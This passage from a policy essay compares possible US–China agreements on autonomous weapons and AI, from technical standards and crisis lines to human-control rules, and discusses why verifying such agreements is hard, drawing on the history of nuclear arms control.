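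A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China and the United States would come under the same pressure. Its members might comply until a neighbour outside the treaty became dangerous. A longer notice period for withdrawal would give diplomats more time but would not reduce the threat from that neighbour.

### What each kind of agreement demands

Governments that distrust each other can still compare agreements by what they would have to give up. In the table, the easiest come first.

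| Agreement | Trust in the rival | Disclosure | Military sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Low | Low: test methods and formats | Low |
| Crisis lines | Low to set up, high when someone has to believe a message | Facts about one incident | Almost none |
| Safeguards | Low if each side acts alone, moderate if it relies on the other's | Moderate | Some |
| Rules of human control | High | High, if the parties want verification | High |

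Standards come first because a navy that records data in an agreed format loses nothing if its rival does not do the same, but standards alone achieve the least. Crisis lines constrain militaries even less, but they depend on trust during a crisis, when it is likely to be lowest. China has declined to answer American calls when relations were bad.

Safeguards benefit an army regardless of what its rival does, but they also require a sacrifice. An army has its own reasons to want drones that lock their guns after losing contact, yet an enemy that knows about the lock can disarm the drones by jamming the link.

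Strict rules of human control require states to give up the most. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons can in theory operate without a constant link and make up for a shortage of soldiers. An army that requires approval for each attack loses much of these advantages. It also has to trust that its enemy is doing the same, since inspectors can verify very little before a war begins.

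The wording of an agreement can move it up or down this list. The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is a rule of human control, but it was easy to make and involved no verification. A standard that obliged armies to publish how often their target recognition fails would be far harder to accept than most rules on behaviour at sea.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this episode to explain why monitoring AI will be difficult even if the technology works.

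Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. He expects this problem to reinforce itself with AI. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data.

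A government that believes it is winning, as Trump's does, has less reason to accept monitoring. Sceptics conclude that the two powers will sign only agreements that change nothing. The history of arms control partly supports this view, since most of the bans that succeeded covered weapons that armies did not value highly.

Rivals have limited even weapons they valued highly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their main nuclear missiles, and at first relied on their own satellites to check compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for other weapons since 1945, so nuclear arms may be an exception. AI may lack two conditions that helped nuclear arms control. Missile silos are large and stay in one place, and each side knew that it could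 not win a nuclear war.

Daley proposes a more modest agreement, in which the two countries could notify each other of their largest training runs without limiting them. Each would then be less likely to overreact to a surprise. This would suit both countries as long as neither expected a short lead to become permanent. He also recommends that experts test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later built their methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI changes too fast to allow two decades of such work. Joint work also carries a risk, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, that research on verification could show evaders how to avoid detection.

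The sceptics are probably right to doubt that the US and China will agree to a verified ban on autonomous weapons in the next few years. Their argument is weaker against measures that benefit a country even if its rival cheats, such as fail-safe drones, better logs and a staffed crisis line. Those measures can also make stricter ones easier to adopt later. The US and Chinese navies could each send an unarmed drone boat on an agreed course, seal its log with a code and give the code to a third country, such as Singapore. A month later they would exchange the logs and check them against the codes. Neither would reveal anything about its weapons, and engineers on both sides would learn whether sealed records work at sea.
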